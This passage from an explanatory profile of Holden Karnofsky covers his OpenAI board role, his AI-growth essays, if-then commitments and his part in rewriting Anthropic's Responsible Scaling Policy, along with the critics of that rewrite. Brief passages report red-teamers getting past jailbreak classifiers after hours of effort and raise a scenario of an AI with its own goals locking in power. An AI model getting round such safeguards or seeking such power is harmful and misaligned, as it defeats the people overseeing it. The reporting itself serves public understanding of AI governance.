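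The exact date Karnofsky left the board is unclear. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* saw him listed on OpenAI's website alongside Will Hurd, who had joined the board in May 2021. The website may have been out of date, but Loeber's timeline also shows him staying on the board for months while his wife was building a rival company.

He may have faced a sharper conflict before that. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the researchers who founded Anthropic had first gone to OpenAI's board to try to push out Sam Altman, the chief executive. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*. If the report is correct, Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board while his brother-in-law was trying to remove its chief executive. The passage relies on three unnamed people and doesn't mention what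 Karnofsky did.

### Was the grant a mistake?

Defenders of the grant say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance while the organization was young. They say confidentiality prevents them from giving details, so outsiders can't check how much influence he had. In 2019, during his term, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. It capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit board in control, but how much Karnofsky influenced those terms is not public.

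Critics argue that Open Philanthropy helped start an AI race. OpenAI went on to build the GPT models and ChatGPT, which pushed other companies to move faster. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have raised its next round of money sooner. The $30 million grant was only 3 percent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced, but it was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI later disclosed it had received. Even so, OpenAI would probably have found the money elsewhere, since it attracted $1 billion from Microsoft two years later.

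The objection about credibility is harder to answer. By publicly describing OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", Open Philanthropy signaled to people worried about AI risk that OpenAI was a good place to work.

Other critics think the real mistake was losing the seat. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, but as an individual rather than its representative. In November 2023 she and three other directors fired Altman. He returned within days, and she left the board.

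Karnofsky has said little in public about the results. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Open Philanthropy had wanted to help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time in their development". He acknowledged that some people believe OpenAI has been bad for the world because it sped up AI.

### The "Most Important Century" essays

In the summer of 2021, shortly after he became co-CEO, Karnofsky began publishing a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that the 21st century could be the most important in human history because of AI.

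He began with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for a couple of centuries, which feels normal but can't last. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Since the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. So growth must eventually slow down or collapse, perhaps after speeding up.

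Karnofsky thought AI could cause the speed-up. He imagined systems that automate all the human work in scientific and technological progress, and called them PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which produced more food and other resources, which supported more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would make it richer still. If growth reached 30 percent a year, the economy would double in under three years instead of the 35 it takes at 2 percent.

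In the last step, centuries of technological change might arrive within years or decades. People might learn to copy human minds onto computers and settle the galaxy. Whoever held power at the time, whether a government, a company or an AI with its own goals, might be able to make their values permanent. Decisions made this century could then affect the future for billions of years.

The second step is the easiest to doubt. A million AI scientists would still have to wait for crops to grow, clinical trials to finish and builders to put up factories, and these delays could keep growth well below explosive rates. The last step also depends on technologies nobody has built. Karnofsky acknowledged that the conclusion sounded wild, but argued that any realistic view of humanity's long-run future sounds wild too.

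In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew partly on work by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy colleague who had estimated the computing power needed to train such a system.

By late 2026, ten years before the first of those dates, AI already does part of the work he described. It writes most of the code at the leading AI labs and does a growing share of their research, though people still supervise it.

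No large economy is growing at anything close to 30 percent a year, so transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense has not arrived. But his estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2060 now looks too cautious.

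## From funder to Anthropic employee, 2023–2026

In February 2023, less than two years after he and Berger became co-CEOs, Karnofsky announced a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety himself. He expected it to last about three months. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he put the chance below 50 percent. He suspected that direct work would help more than grantmaking, and he also said he would rather help build several organizations than run one indefinitely.

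Karnofsky never went back to running Open Philanthropy. In July 2023 Berger became sole CEO, and Karnofsky became Director of AI Strategy. He also stopped serving as vice chair of GiveWell's board that year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky began his leave by working on safety standards for AI companies. This work led him to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, where he became an unpaid adviser. In 2023 he and METR developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer announces in advance which protections it will need before it builds or releases more capable models. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page now lists him as no longer affiliated.

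He later described three goals for these policies. A public target would push a company to finish its safeguards on time, governments could turn practices that worked into law, and testing would help people agree on how dangerous the models were. He says he never expected the policies to produce a long voluntary pause in AI development.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), an assessment published by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

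In 2024 Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. His main paper there, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, stated the idea in a general form, that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. His running example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the expertise to make one, so a model that could replace an expert would greatly increase the number who could try.

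The company would first test whether its model had this ability, perhaps by comparing novices who used it with novices who didn't. If it did, the company would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get such help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the safeguards. If the protections weren't ready, the company would delay the model.

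People who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule, since a skeptic would expect its condition never to be met. But a careful company might stop while a careless one kept going. Karnofsky therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model.

### What he found at Anthropic

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it. He joined full-time in January 2025 as a member of technical staff, advising the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. By February he was pressing for a rewrite, which Anthropic released a year later. The same day, he published a long account of what he thought the old policy had done well and badly.

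The old policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail. That level covered models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required defenses against misuse and theft. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

His best evidence for the old policy concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers to block dangerous material. Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because the RSP called for it. The classifiers also had to run cheaply inside Anthropic's products and on partners' platforms, and staff had to handle complaints when harmless requests were blocked. He thinks that without a public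 goal only some teams would have cooperated, leaving the defenses weak.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025. Karnofsky isn't sure that stopping the jailbreaks they target deserved so much effort, but he takes the result as proof that such a policy can make a company do safety work it would otherwise neglect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the defenses would hinder a serious attacker. He estimated that a determined person could jailbreak any model in about 10 hours. But his example involved a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's new protections covered only biological weapons at the time. The testers behind that example later got past the biological defenses too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and Anthropic fixed the flaw after they reported it.

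The RSP had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how much data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a large model out. But Karnofsky worries that this drew attention from routine improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop technically skilled employees from stealing a model they were allowed to use. As the deadline approached, Anthropic settled the question by amending a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders. The change took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month the company activated ASL-3.

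Karnofsky complained mainly about the levels above ASL-3. Staff generally read them as requiring protection against government-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" to achieve.

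If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it might have to stop. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked.

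### Version 3.0

The third version of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model reaches a dangerous capability | Anthropic must have the matching safeguards in place or pause, unless an escape clause applies | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections, recommends stronger ones for the whole industry and decides whether to go ahead |
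| Protection against theft by governments | A requirement for later models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Plans for new safeguards | Higher levels that Anthropic would define later | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic may change |
| Reporting | Tied mainly to particular models and thresholds | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk |

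Karnofsky wanted the goals in the Roadmap to be ambitious but achievable. By analogy, he said he would run a five-kilometer race faster if he aimed for a personal best than if he aimed for a world record. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" projects on new kinds of computer security. Anthropic reported that it had done so by April 2, less than six weeks later, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, so meeting this goal is only weak evidence that the method is effective.

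Risk Reports are supposed to describe how dangerous Anthropic's models are overall. Karnofsky thought staff would find it easier to be honest in them if no conclusion automatically forced the company to pause. One LessWrong commenter objected that if the threat of a pause tempts a company to understate danger, it can't be trusted to govern itself, and removing the threat leaves it free to release unsafe models. Karnofsky replied that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, such as people feel when admitting a mistake, not pressure from executives.

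Even if he is right about the source of the pressure, some of it will remain. A report that finds a high risk could still drive away Anthropic's customers or bring in regulators. But it would no longer trigger a pause, so staff should have less reason than before to avoid that finding.

### Did Anthropic break its promises?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest case against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he welcomed the company's candor but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other.

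Much of his evidence came from Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Habryka also quoted an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear", cited a passage in bold type that committed the company to pausing, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He now says he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change. That reading is possible, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would really do, and Hubinger gave no hint that the company might change the rule first.

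Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, added that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the voluntary commitments were meant to show lawmakers what worked. He also conceded that Anthropic's early statements had made the policy sound much more ironclad than it was, which he said showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own.

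Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and he took "significant responsibility" for the change. But he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. He asked for specifics about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it, since he had seen few apart from Hubinger's comments. Habryka and Thomas said Karnofsky himself had been consistent. METR's original proposal and his Carnegie paper had each included an escape clause, so the charge applies more to the company than to him.

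The escape clauses don't fully excuse Anthropic, however, because they became broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the first RSP let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to cases where a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold.

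Karnofsky's stronger argument is that the pause would not have worked. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. Nine months later, after much research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a long "grey zone" like this before future dangers too. He thinks a company that paused during one would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has listed some in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a rule.

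He offers no direct evidence of how governments or rivals would react, because no leading developer had tried a long pause. His prediction is plausible for a pause based on uncertain tests, but less plausible for one that followed clear evidence of danger. The old policy would have required a pause in either case.

Even some harsh critics agreed that the old policy could not continue. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said the company should still answer for having made the promise. He also blamed the whole if-then approach for drawing people and money away from efforts to slow AI directly. Karnofsky replied that testing for dangerous capabilities had been popular before anyone proposed if-then commitments, and that he had seen even less political appetite for slowing AI down.

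Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place. It had also promised to try to match a rival's safeguards when those were more effective and cost about the same.

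Williams and Freund still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding any transparency, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. They suggested easy additions, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of highly capable models. They argued that Anthropic should also push harder for regulation if the real obstacle is that companies can't act alone. Karnofsky himself had written that safety can't be left to the companies.

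### After the rewrite

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026, version 3.1 stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic evaluates itself. Version 3.3 followed in May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

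In September, Dario Amodei went further than Karnofsky had in February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers had to slow the improvement of AI models so that work on the risks could keep up.

The next month Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, included version 3.0 in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his defense of the new RSP as a claim that Anthropic needed the flexibility.

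One of Amodei's nine decisions bears directly on Karnofsky's case. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February but held them back from general release until June while it strengthened their safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought the delay had used up much of a lead of several months. Version 3.0 doesn't list hacking among its risk categories, so its thresholds apparently didn't require the delay. This supports Karnofsky's view that a policy depends on having people inside the company who take it seriously. It also means that outsiders would have had no rule to hold Anthropic to if it had released the models sooner.

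In November, Amodei announced a small restriction that Anthropic would adopt without waiting for its rivals. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

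### Conflicts of interest

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and is the brother-in-law of its chief executive. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic had not announced his hiring. He then led the removal of a commitment that could have stopped the company from training new models. Such a halt would probably have reduced the value of his wife's shares. By late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which would make the founders' stakes much easier to sell. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the remainder could still be a fortune.

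One LessWrong commenter was astonished that people had written so much about version 3.0 without mentioning the financial conflict. The conflict is a good reason to discount Karnofsky's account of what happened inside the company, which outsiders can't check. It matters less for his argument that the old policy was unworkable, since Habryka, who has no such conflict and is one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, reached the same conclusion. Williams and Freund also largely agreed with Karnofsky, though Open Philanthropy has funded GovAI.

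Karnofsky may also still be a director of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The encyclopedia entry *Coefficient Giving* lists him as one, though it may be out of date. If the entry is correct, an Anthropic employee sits on the board of one of the largest funders of AI safety research, including work by groups that scrutinize Anthropic.

He has acknowledged a similar problem for the company as a whole. Anthropic wants outside reviewers without ties that could bias them, but he wrote that many of its employees share a social circle with AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. One of those nonprofits is METR, which previously worked with him to design these policies. By October 2026, METR had examined Anthropic's risk reporting, and Mowshowitz reports that it questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.
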